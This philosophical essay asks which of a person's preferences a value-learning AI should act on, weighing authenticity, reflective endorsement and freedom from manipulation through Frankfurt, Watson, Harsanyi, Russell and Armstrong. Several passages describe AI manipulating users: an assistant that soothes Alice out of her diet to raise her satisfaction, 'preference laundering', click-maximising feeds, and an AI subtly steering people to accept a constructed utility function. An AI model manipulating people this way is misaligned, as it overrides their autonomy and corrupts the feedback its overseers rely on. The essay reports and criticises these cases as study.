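# Which human preferences an AI system should satisfy: authenticity and freedom from manipulation as criteria

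## The problem of choosing among a person's preferences

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system infers what people want from their words, choices or feedback, and acts on the result. Designers do not have to write down in advance everything a person cares about, but they still have to decide which of the person's preferences the system should act on, and better inference cannot settle that. People's preferences conflict and change over time. Some form under pressure, through manipulation by others, or because of the system itself. One proposal is to count a preference only if the person would endorse it on reflection. Another is to count it only if it formed without manipulation. Both draw on an older philosophical debate about autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own life.

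### How a system learns what someone wants

The techniques in common use turn preferences into numbers. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward function, a numerical scoring of outcomes, that would explain it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs, the developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and training then pushes the system towards outputs that score highly. Either way the designers need an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is Boltzmann rationality, which gives the probability that a person makes choice *c*:

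$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here *U* is the person's utility, 𝔼 takes its expected value, and β measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the better option. If a burger has one more unit of utility for her than a salad, the model predicts that she orders the burger about 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and about 95 per cent when β is 3. To learn her preferences, an AI system uses the formula in reverse, finding the *U* that best explains a record of her orders.

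That inference is uncertain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that observed choices cannot rule out that a person is systematically acting *against* her preferences, even if one favours simpler explanations. Flipping the signs of both β and *U* leaves every predicted probability unchanged. More important here, *U* does not show how a person's preferences formed. Someone who discovered burgers on her own gets the same *U* as someone an advertiser spent a year persuading, if they order the same meals.

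### Kinds of preference and targets of alignment

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this choice. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

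A stated preference is what a person says she wants, and Alice has stated two that contradict each other. A revealed preference is what her choices suggest, which here means her record of orders. An informed preference is what she would want if her relevant factual beliefs were correct: if she dropped the diet because she misread a blood test as an all-clear, her informed preference may still be for the diet. (Some writers use "ideal preference" for a more demanding notion, on which the person must be rational as well as informed.)

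What people say they prefer often differs from what they do. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reviews the evidence on this gap and notes that behaviour may reflect a constraint or a trade-off with some other value. Choices are also not always orderly enough to reveal a preference. Li cites two decision experiments in which roughly half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

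Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that people partly construct their preferences as they answer. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two figures carry the same information. Kanwal and Tran also sort preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. Alice's craving for a burger and her wish to be someone who looks after herself belong to different layers. Present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards, could produce her second request without any change of mind.

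The options widen again once preferences of any kind are only one candidate among several. Li follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in treating instructions, preferences, interests and values as distinct things with which an AI system might align. Gabriel's list has six entries, and Alice's assistant would act differently under most of them:

- Instructions: it does what she tells it. She has told it two incompatible things, and the earlier instruction was precisely about how to treat later ones.
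- Expressed intentions: it does what she means, so it has to work out whether "disregard that" covers tonight or the rest of her life.
- Revealed preferences: it goes by what her behaviour shows she prefers.
- Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed.
- Interests: it does what is best for her, which may well mean no fast food whatever she says.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that.

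Guidance for deployed assistants tends to mix these. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out how the company Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave. It asks the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them, the unstated standards a good answer would meet, the user's right to decide matters within their own life, and the user's long-term wellbeing. It leaves the model to judge how to balance these considerations. In Alice's case, the last two conflict.

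No entry on Gabriel's list, as it stands, mentions how a person came by what she wants.

### One request, three histories

Suppose Alice's second request reaches the assistant in exactly the same words in each of these cases.

- (a) She thought it over. She decided that she had been too strict with herself, that she enjoys this food, and that she accepts the risk.
- (b) Developers trained the assistant to maximise her satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits did. It soothed them, and she stopped worrying.
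- (c) For years she has had no affordable alternative to fast food, and by now she has stopped wanting one.

Version (b) is the story as Carroll and colleagues tell it, and the other two are variations. The later Alice is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, while the earlier Alice would have found the outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative. They ask which of her preferences should have "authority and legitimacy". The assistant pursued Alice's satisfaction, which was easier to achieve by changing what satisfied her. Nobody wanted her to eat badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a related but more deliberate practice, "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users towards commercially or politically useful wants, then serves those wants as though they had been the users'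 own all along.

History (c) is a case of adaptive preference, a preference that has shrunk to fit the few options a person has. It involves no manipulator, and possibly no other person's intention. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Li cites on adaptive preference, argued that people in deprived circumstances may come to want less, so whether their wants are satisfied is a poor guide to how well their lives go.

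There is a reasonable case for ignoring how Alice came to want the meal. In each history she is an adult asking for a legal meal, and a cashier who demanded to know how she had come to want it would be insufferable. But in (b) the assistant, unlike the cashier, spent months talking her out of her diet, and if it treats (b) like (a), it is rewarded for having changed her. Even if the history matters, that does not necessarily mean the assistant should refuse. In (c), a refusal might leave her without dinner.

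### What makes a preference one's own

If anything separates the three histories, it is how far the request is Alice's own, which is a question for theories of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) describes autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person, living by reasons and motives that are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. Autonomy differs from freedom, which concerns whether a person can act on her desires rather than whether those desires are hers to begin with. In history (c), Alice lacks some freedom because she cannot afford other food, but philosophers disagree about whether she also lacks autonomy in her taste for burgers.

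Theories of autonomy usually include two kinds of conditions. Competence conditions require that a person be able to govern her own life. Accounts differ on the details, but they typically require rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that a preference be the person's own, and much of the dispute is about what that means. The most influential proposals consider whether she endorses the preference through a second-order preference, which is a preference about her own preferences.

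A person can meet one condition and fail the other. In history (b), Alice may reason as clearly as ever and have good self-control, so if something is wrong with her request, it is that the request isn't authentic. Someone who is very drunk may ask for something he has wanted for years. That wish is authentic, but he is in no state to act on it.

Philosophers also apply autonomy to single traits or motives as well as to whole persons. The encyclopedia's example is the addicted smoker, who is autonomous in general but, on some views, not with respect to smoking. A system choosing among a person's preferences needs this narrower notion so that it can question whether one preference is autonomous without questioning whether the person is.

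The distinction between basic and ideal autonomy matters just as much here. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. A plausible account of it has to include most adults, because legal and moral responsibility, equal political standing, and protection against paternalism (interference with a person for her own good) depend on it. Ideal autonomy is an achievement that requires being as authentic as possible and free of manipulative or self-distorting influences, and perhaps nobody has it.

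Confusing the two would do damage in a deployed system. Everyone's tastes owe something to parents, friends, advertising and what the local shops stock. A system that satisfied only ideally autonomous preferences would find almost nothing to satisfy, and substituting its own judgement for the user's could always be justified. But a test of basic autonomy is too weak to distinguish the cases, since Alice passes it in all three histories. To separate (b) from (a), an authenticity condition therefore needs an intermediate test that applies to the particular preference, detects what the assistant did to her, and still accepts ordinary tastes.

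### Selecting preferences and limiting influence

Designers can use criteria such as authenticity and freedom from manipulation to select which of a person's existing preferences a system satisfies, and also to limit how the system may influence people. Kanwal and Tran argue that most alignment work concerns which values to select and neglects how people form them. They would treat alignment as the problem of governing how an AI system affects the way preferences develop. Carroll and colleagues offer the dynamic-reward model as a formal tool for studying this effect. In it, the system's actions can change the person's reward function.

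Neither use can replace the other. A system with a selection rule but no limit on its influence can create preferences that satisfy the rule. Carroll and colleagues' later Alice approves of her new eating habits, so a rule that required only her approval would accept the change the assistant caused. A limit on the assistant's influence would have prevented history (b) but not history (c), where the assistant influenced nobody. It also doesn't settle what Alice's assistant should do if a restaurant chain's chatbot soothed her and the assistant only receives the order.

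Too strict a rule for selecting among preferences also denies an adult what she asked for, whereas too strict a limit on influence makes the system give up some ways of persuading her, including a few that might have helped. That is a reason to accept a more demanding standard for influence than for selection, and some published guidance is loosely in line with this. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's commentary on its rules for how its models should behave, explains that the company does not want models choosing which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The parallel is loose because the passage on instructions concerns the good of society, not the authenticity of a user's wants.

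Askell and Carlsmith apply an endorsement condition directly to influence, counting a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. They list flattery and manipulation among the things people commonly see as corrosive. Any such limit depends on what counts as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with honest, rational persuasion that leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs, and acknowledges that researchers disagree about where the line falls.

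### Four views

On the question of selection, four positions compete:

- The system should satisfy people's preferences as they stand, correcting only for false beliefs, so that Alice gets her meal in every history unless a factual mistake lies behind the request.
- The system should satisfy the preferences a person endorses on reflection, whatever their origin, which is a structural account because it looks to how a preference fits the rest of her present attitudes.
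- The system should satisfy only preferences that formed in the right way, which is a historical account and can separate (a) from (b) even if Alice endorses her request equally in both.
- The system should look beyond endorsement and origin to what the person wants and the conditions she lives in, as substantive accounts of autonomy do, or else to the norms of the system's own social role, which is what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose.

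## Satisfying preferences as they stand, corrected only for false beliefs

William James held that we ought to satisfy any demand, however slight, for its own sake, unless some other creature demands the opposite. "If not, prove why not," he wrote, in a passage that the essay collection *Preferences* quotes at its front. On his view, anyone who wants to refuse Alice's request for fast food must justify refusing it. The collection pairs him with John Rawls, who thought that the strength of a desire is no better an argument for satisfying it than the strength of a conviction is for its truth. People who defend satisfying preferences as they stand usually concede part of Rawls's point by correcting for factual mistakes, but they ignore where a preference came from.

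Much current practice in AI follows a version of this view that doesn't correct for false beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it preferentism. As they define it, preferentists consider a system aligned with a single person when it satisfies her preferences as fully as it can.

The best reason to ignore a preference's origin is that every preference has one, and many are unflattering. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes how people acquire many of their tastes largely unconsciously, by repeating what turned out well and copying others. In the process, they come to value for its own sake what they first valued as a means. An engineering student, for example, learns mathematics because he needs it for his calculations, then comes to enjoy it for itself. Harsanyi accepts that personal experience and social influence will leave even perfectly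 informed people wanting different things, and he does not treat that as a defect. Anyone who wants to disqualify a preference because of its history therefore has to say which of these causes are bad.

### When correcting the belief is enough

Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment and medicine B would do almost nothing, but Ron asks for B because he thinks it is the best. His informed preference is for A, whether his mistake came from a misprinted leaflet or a salesman's lie. Correcting false beliefs can therefore undo manipulation that worked by deception, without anyone having to investigate it. Nobody has to overrule Ron either, since a doctor can tell him about A and he will probably ask for it.

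In earlier work, Harsanyi set further requirements. He defined a person's "true preferences" as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last two requirements resemble competence conditions because they concern how well she is thinking now, so a preference that was formed in a bad way can still meet them.

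Harsanyi also requires that a preference be genuine. He rules out compulsions, such as a neurotic's constant hand-washing, and fashionable tastes that people pretend to have until they convince themselves. He says that people with these fashionable tastes have different preferences underneath, but allows that they may no longer know what those preferences are. In that case, it is hard to see what disqualifies the taste except that it began as a pretence. Even Harsanyi therefore seems to need a small test of origin, which is awkward for a view that otherwise ignores origins.

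Harsanyi also leaves out sadism, envy, resentment and malice when he adds up what is good for a society, however well informed they are. He argues that our duty to help other people get what they want rests on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. This test judges a preference by its content rather than its origin, so it excludes a cruel wish even if someone reached it by calm reflection, and keeps a kind wish even if a con man planted it.

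The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure that goes beyond correcting false beliefs. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, without anyone pressing values on her. The desires that survive count as rational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on his theory, describes the procedure as an attempt to modify associations learned in childhood through conditioning. In an example from Harsanyi that fits Brandt's procedure, a man dislikes someone he has just met because that person's accent reminds him of a bad teacher. He may have no false belief to correct, since he knows this is a different person. But if he dwells on the difference, the dislike may fade without anyone having to decide whether it was authentic.

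But a desire may survive the procedure for poor reasons. Harsanyi objects that an addict's craving would count as rational if the procedure failed to extinguish it, even if the addict himself had concluded that he would be better off without the drug. Harsanyi would go by the addict's considered judgement instead. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two readings of the criterion. On the first, surviving the procedure is what makes a desire rational, whatever the reason it survived. On the second, survival is a sign of some merit the desire already had, which Brandt would then need to account for separately.

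### Learning which life a person would prefer

The computer scientist Stuart Russell bases a general design for AI on people's preferences. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

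The preferences in question are about whole future lives. In a passage from *Human Compatible* that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as highly uncertain. This helps with Alice's inconsistency because the assistant can treat both her old instruction and her new request as evidence about how she ranks a life with more fast food against one with better health, rather than as rival commands.

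The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let her decide. Let *U* be the value to Alice of some action the machine is considering, with 0 for doing nothing. If the machine asks first, and she allows the action only when *U* is positive, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the machine's expected value from asking, and the right side is its expected value from deciding alone. Suppose the machine assigns a 60 per cent probability to her welcoming the order (worth +1) and a 40 per cent probability to her regretting it (−1). Ordering without asking has an expected value of 0.2. Asking has an expected value of 0.6, because she will veto the order if she would regret it. The calculation assumes that asking has no drawbacks and that she knows her own *U*.

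Asking Alice protects her from a machine that has misread her preferences, but not from one that has changed them, because she answers with whatever preferences she has by then. Russell calls the plasticity of human preferences a matter "of great importance" and includes it among the open problems. It raises the philosophical problem of how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change over time, and the practical problem of how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

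His example of influence that is already happening is social media. He claims that an algorithm built to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably. He blames the algorithm's fixed objective, but does not settle whether a later, better system should satisfy the tastes that the first one created.

### Why leave the last word to the person

Two arguments support the refusal to test origins. One concerns the authority of the person whose preference it is:

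1. A competent adult has authority over her own life, within limits set by other people's interests.
2. That authority includes acting on preferences that other people think she should not have.
3. A test of origin lets someone else set aside what she wants because of how she came to want it.
4. So a test of origin takes away authority that belongs to her.

Harsanyi defends the second premise because he thinks it morally unacceptable to ask a mentally competent adult to live by our preferences. He also thinks we have no rational basis for defining her interests by our standards, and he finds it hard to imagine what an argument for doing so would look like. He describes a gifted young man, Peter, who chooses a career in history over one in mathematics. An observer can reasonably say that Peter has overestimated his talent or his chances of a job. But if Peter does not care which subject is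 intrinsically worthier, saying that mathematics is worthier does not show that he chose wrongly.

This is persuasive about Peter, but it supports the second premise better than the conclusion. Someone can object to a recruiter hypnotising Peter into choosing history without having any opinion about the worth of history. The recruiter would also have already taken over part of Peter's authority, and acting on the preference may complete the takeover. Defenders can answer that Peter does not get his authority back when a second outsider overrules him. That seems right, but it does not rule out responses milder than overruling him.

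Dropping the test does not prevent paternalism either. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) imagines a patient who refuses treatment she needs because she is afraid of the pain. A machine that serves her preferences over whole lives might conclude that she "really wants" the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into having it. Harsanyi guards against this by separating what a person's informed preference is from what others may do about it. He would allow coercion against self-damaging behaviour only if the damage to the person would be utterly intolerable or innocent bystanders would suffer serious harm. He does allow people to withhold help, so they may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink even though they may not stop him from drinking by force.

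The other argument is about who would run the test:

1. No test of authenticity applies itself, so some person, company or AI system must decide which preferences pass.
2. Some preferences are unwelcome to whoever decides, because they cost money or threaten the decider's position.
3. A judge who can disqualify preferences as inauthentic has a reason to disqualify the unwelcome ones, and the person cannot easily answer, because the judge can treat her protest as more evidence that she is not herself.
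4. So a judge with power over people is likely to misuse the test, and people are safer without one.

Suppose a customer tells a company's assistant that she wants to cancel her subscription. The company would benefit if the assistant decided that a rival's advertising had put the idea in her head. Russell worries about a similar power. When critics ask who decides which values go into the machine, he replies, in the passage that Gardels reprints, that putting in values is the mistake he wants to avoid. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, he accepts that people may want things that are morally wrong, but thinks this is still better than having one programmer impose ideals on everyone.

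This second argument is strong against a company judging its own customers and weaker against an independent body whose decisions people can appeal. It also counts against correcting beliefs, because someone has to decide which beliefs are false. Harsanyi admits that nobody has direct access to the correct information, so whoever works out another person's informed preferences has to rely on the best information they have, and two observers may reach different answers. His rule against compulsions also needs a judge. Rawls imagined a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass, and Harsanyi classes him as probably disturbed, on the principle that the more pointless behaviour seems, the more likely a disturbance is. A hostile judge could use that principle to dismiss many preferences.

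A defender can reply that facts are easier to contest. Ron can ask another doctor about the claim regarding medicine A, but it is unclear whom Alice could ask about the claim that her wish is not really hers. This reply is good if the system tells people the facts and then does what they ask, but much weaker if the system silently acts on its prediction of what they would want.

### A desire that survives the facts

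Suppose the staff of a retreat centre want Paul's money. They never lie to him, but they are warm when he donates and cool when he does not. After a year, he wants to give them most of his income. Then he learns exactly what they did. He believes it, thinks it over during a quiet weekend at home, and still wants to give.

Paul has no false belief to correct. He has the facts, he has reasoned carefully and he is calm, so his desire counts as a true preference in Harsanyi's sense. It does not look like a compulsion, and he is not fooling himself about what he wants. Brandt's procedure might weaken the desire if the conditioning was shallow. If the conditioning was thorough, the desire will survive, and it will count as rational if Brandt's test accepts survival for any reason. This is perverse, because a more skilful manipulator then produces a more rational desire. As Paul donates every month,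 Russell's machine would assign a higher probability to his preferring this life.

One reply is that Paul was mistaken at some point, because he must have thought that the staff simply liked him. Plenty of real manipulation probably does depend on a false belief like that, and correcting it will often be enough. But Paul still has the desire even though he no longer holds the belief.

A defender can also accept the result. Paul's desire grew much as the engineering student's love of mathematics did, because the activity brought rewards, and an informed and calm Paul is better placed than anyone else to say how his money should be used. The drawback of this reply is that it treats the centre's method as irrelevant to whether others should help Paul act on the desire.

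A more convincing reply is that the centre acted wrongly, so the law should stop it from treating people this way but leave Paul free to spend his money as he likes. This respects his authority over his own spending and still condemns what happened to him. The reply works less well when the manipulator is also the one satisfying the preference, because the manipulator then benefits by satisfying it. Defenders would need a separate limit on influence to cover that case.

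Asking whether Paul approves of having this desire would replace the view with one based on reflective endorsement. An ambitious version of the reflective view is extrapolated volition, which means acting on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

### The verdict on Alice

In history (a), where Alice thought it over and accepted the risk, the assistant orders the meal. Harsanyi permits withholding help with activities that go against a person's own interests, but he defines those interests by her informed preferences, which here favour the meal.

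In history (c), where Alice has had no affordable alternative for years, the assistant again orders the meal, unless she is mistaken about what she can afford. If a cheap grocer has opened nearby, for example, the assistant should tell her. If she isn't mistaken, ordering the meal seems right for tonight. The same reasoning is less attractive when someone is deciding whether to open a grocer there, since Alice's lack of interest in other food would count against opening one.

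In history (b), the answer depends on whether the assistant's soothing left her with a false belief. If she now believes that fast food is harmless for someone with her health problems, the assistant should correct her and ask again. But if she knows the risk and has just stopped minding, her request stands. Requiring her to be calm does not help, because the assistant made her calm. Under Russell's version, the assistant might hesitate, since it can weigh her earlier instruction as evidence about the life she prefers. It would then have a reason to check with her before ordering, and she would tell it to go ahead.

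## Satisfying the preferences a person endorses on reflection

Paul knows how the retreat centre's staff trained him to want to give them most of his income. On a structural account, the desire is still his own if he approves of having it, whatever the staff did to produce it, and a system acting for him should treat it as what he wants. If he wishes he could be rid of the desire, it is not his own, and the system should not treat it as what he wants.

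### Frankfurt's three addicts

The best-known version of this idea comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). It distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as eat a burger, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. Frankfurt thinks that many animals have first-order desires, and that some even seem to deliberate, but that only humans appear to want to have different desires.

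He then narrows the idea to second-order volitions. People usually have several desires at once, and he uses "will" for the one that moves someone to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. As a contrast, he imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly put it out of reach before the craving arrives. If an assistant ordered the drug because the doctor said "I want to want it," it would have misunderstood him.

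Frankfurt's main examples are three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. He therefore identifies with that desire and withdraws from the other, so it makes sense for him to say that a force other than his own drives him to the drug. The wanton may have the same conflict, and may be clever about getting his supply, but he does not care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He would take the drug whether or not he wanted to act on the craving, so his will is not free. But Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely, because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on.

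Frankfurt was writing about free will and moral responsibility, and he did not propose a rule for which of someone's desires other people should satisfy. Used as such a rule, his account would favor the unwilling addict's wish to refrain and treat the willing addict's craving as his own, though it would not settle whether anyone should supply him. It would give no guidance about the wanton. Frankfurt counts young children as wantons and denies that wantons are persons, which MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on his theory call a bit stipulative. Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that his usage is somewhat arbitrary.

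A larger difficulty for value learning is that most people have never considered whether they want to want tea. A system that waited for explicit endorsement would ignore most of what they want. A more workable rule is to count a preference unless the person disowns it. This is reasonably close to Frankfurt's view, since he allows that people's desires can match their second-order volitions without any forethought, as when someone who wants to be kind simply is kind. He also allows second-order volitions to be capricious. Reflective endorsement, meaning approval after considering the matter, is a stricter standard than his.

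Behaviour can be a poor guide to which desires a person endorses, since all three addicts take the drug. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) similarly argues that social media recommendation systems frustrate people's second-order desires when they rely on signals such as likes, comments and shares. In a simplified scoring formula that Brown reproduces, the probability that a user will like a post has a weight of 1, the probability of a comment 3 and the probability of a share 10. The formula includes deductions for such things as clickbait, but it has no term for whether the user wants to be someone who spends the evening on these posts.

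### Values and plans

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, agrees that people can be at odds with their own desires but thinks ranking desires by order is the wrong explanation. He distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which involves judging it good or worth doing. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in acting on the urge, so the urges are not small values that larger ones outweigh.

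Watson defines a person's valuational system as the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered. He identifies her values with the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. On his account, her actions are unfree when what moves her operates independently of what she values.

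Watson refers to a cool moment because a strong desire can temporarily colour a person's judgement. Someone may think a third drink is an excellent idea during the evening, but not before or after it. Moral language also doesn't guarantee that a person is expressing her values. A woman brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may recoil from it and feel guilty, even though she sees no reason to stay married. Watson would not count that aversion among her values, so a system that took her talk of wickedness at face value would misidentify what she values.

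Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, instead appeals to a person's long-term plans and policies, including policies about which desires to treat as reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that plans help make a person more than a sequence of mental states, so it is reasonable to think they help determine whether a desire has her support.

The three accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same request. Suppose Nadia has a policy of ignoring her work email after dinner, but tonight she asks her assistant to open her inbox. She wants to act on her desire to check it, though she thinks an evening off would be better on balance. On Frankfurt's account, the desire is her own. On Watson's, it conflicts with her values, and on Bratman's, she does not endorse it unless she has revised the policy. An assistant instructed to do what Nadia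 endorses therefore cannot decide whether to open the inbox without choosing among these accounts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls all three accounts coherentist and points out that, under the strict versions, it does not matter where a person's higher-order attitudes came from or whether they are rational or well informed.

### What authorises the endorsement?

If a desire needs the backing of a second-order volition, the volition may need backing as well. A third-order desire could provide it, but that desire would then need backing too. Watson argues that second-order volitions are just desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions, not caring which of them prevails.

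Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He says that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. If it means more, then decisive commitment, rather than the orders of desire, explains what makes a desire her own.

In later writing Frankfurt largely accepted that second option. He came to think that a person makes a desire her own by deciding in its favour wholeheartedly, meaning with no remaining conflict about where she stands. He compared this to checking a sum, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total could keep checking for ever, but stopping there is not arbitrary, because she is confident that further checks would agree.

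This is a good answer to the regress, but the comparison also shows the answer's limits. The column has a correct total whether or not anyone is confident about it. If a person's commitment is what makes a desire her own, her confidence that she would keep endorsing it cannot be evidence of any such independent fact. It shows only that her mind is made up, which could be the result of skilful manipulation.

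Watson stops the regress differently. A person can reject some of her values only by relying on other values she holds, so she cannot step back from all of them at once and still have a point of view from which to judge. That seems right, and it explains why the questioning has to end somewhere, but it does not show that the values it ends with are free of other people's influence.

### Acknowledging, approving and accepting

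Identifying with a desire might mean only acknowledging it as part of oneself, or it might mean approving of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on autonomy in moral and political philosophy points out that neither works well as a test. Acknowledgement is too weak, since an unwilling addict can acknowledge his craving as a fact about himself. Approval is too strong because people do not fully approve of many traits that are clearly theirs.

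Suppose Tom watches an hour of terrible television every night. He would say that the taste is his own but that he does not think much of it. He would refuse a pill that removed it. A system that satisfied only the preferences he approves of would stop recommending the programmes, which looks like a mistake.

Frankfurt's later work takes a middle position, on which it is enough for a person to be satisfied with a desire, meaning that she has no interest in changing it. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Watson also later conceded that his account had tied a person's own will too closely to her judgement of what is best. People sometimes do something wholeheartedly because it is fun, without being compelled to, even though they think something else would be better.

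The weaker test fits Tom's case, but a person can also stop wanting to change because she is tired or has given up. If that kind of satisfaction is enough, a desire can become her own because she ran out of energy to resist it. If it isn't enough, the account needs a condition on how she became satisfied, so it depends partly on her history after all.

### The tainted endorser

Marilyn Friedman and Irving Thalberg raised an objection that is harder to answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, oppression or manipulation may taint a person's judgements about herself as much as her everyday decisions. When she reflects, she may be rationalising or deceiving herself.

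Consider a woman whose family taught her that ambition is ugly in women. She wants to apply for a promotion and is ashamed of wanting it. A system that favours endorsed desires will act on her shame and help her avoid applying. This is worse than overlooking her family's influence, because the system rejects the desire that influence had not shaped.

One reply is to accept the result. Frankfurt sees nothing incoherent in someone else being responsible for a person's having a free will. He says that a willing addict and the person who deliberately addicted him may both be fully responsible for his taking the drug. This reply has a fair point behind it, since endorsements have outside causes just as ordinary tastes do.

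The reply is more convincing about responsibility than about value learning. One can hold Paul responsible for his donations and still think that the retreat centre should not be the one to collect them. In 1971, Frankfurt needed only the claim about responsibility.

Another reply, found in some accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, also requires that the person now be able to evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires and change them in response. If indoctrination has left her unable to question her attitudes, her indoctrinators are in effect governing her. This requirement would exclude the most severe cases. But the woman who is ashamed of her ambition may be able to reason about it and still conclude, from premises her family gave her, that she should be ashamed.

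In Alfred Mele's case of Ann and Beth, brainwashing gives one woman the other's values. Defenders of the reflective endorsement criterion can add a requirement that the endorsement itself have an acceptable history. That probably gives the best verdict on the brainwashed woman, but it means abandoning a purely structural account. Mele designed the case to force this choice.

### Building endorsement into value learning

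Stuart Armstrong's impossibility result with Mindermann shows how little a person's behaviour alone reveals about her preferences. Armstrong has also proposed a way to construct a utility function from her preferences and her preferences about them. He begins with partial preferences, which compare situations in her own mental model while holding most things fixed, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. To find more of them, a system would ask short hypothetical questions about situations close to her current one, since longer questioning could create new preferences. It would then extend these preferences to new situations, weight them by their strength and add them up.

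Meta-preferences enter by changing the weights. In simplified form,

$$U_H = \sum_i (w_i + m_i)\,u_i$$

where *u*ᵢ scores outcomes according to one preference, *w*ᵢ is that preference's strength, and *m*ᵢ is the adjustment that the person's meta-preferences make to it. Suppose someone's craving for cigarettes has a weight of 5 and her wish to be healthy has a weight of 4. If she strongly wants to be free of the craving, the adjustment might be −3, which leaves the craving at 2, and health wins. If she only vaguely wishes it away, the adjustment might be −0.5, and the craving still wins at 4.5.

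Armstrong's approach differs from Frankfurt's, in which the unwilling addict's second-order volition determines which desire is truly his, however strong the craving. Armstrong explicitly allows a strong love for a particular person to survive a weak wish to conform to some formal standard. In effect, he accepts Watson's complaint that higher-order desires are just more desires competing with the rest, but gives them a special way of competing. The regress is less of a problem here because the calculation can stop at the highest meta-preference the person actually has. But Armstrong has to order meta-preferences so that each applies only to those below it, and he leaves self-referring ones, such as "simple meta-preferences should count for less", as an unsolved problem.

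He also does not aim for an ideal utility function, so a bigot's will be bigoted unless the bigotry depends on factual errors. He expects people to resist when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving them in constructing the utility function to win their agreement, but also raises the possibility that the AI might subtly manipulate them towards accepting the result if it seemed safe enough. Anyone who cares about authenticity should object to this, because the person's approval is supposed to be evidence that the system has found her preferences, and it isn't evidence of that if the system obtained it by manipulation.

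Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a more modest approach, in which a language model helps a person to work out what she thinks and then judges new cases on her behalf. It works as follows:

1. The system groups examples of an agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the user a typical one from each group.
2. She says what is good or bad about each, and the language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider.
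3. She responds, and can go back and revise her feedback if her view has changed.
4. The system asks her about the example on which it is least certain, and then uses the whole conversation to classify new behaviour.

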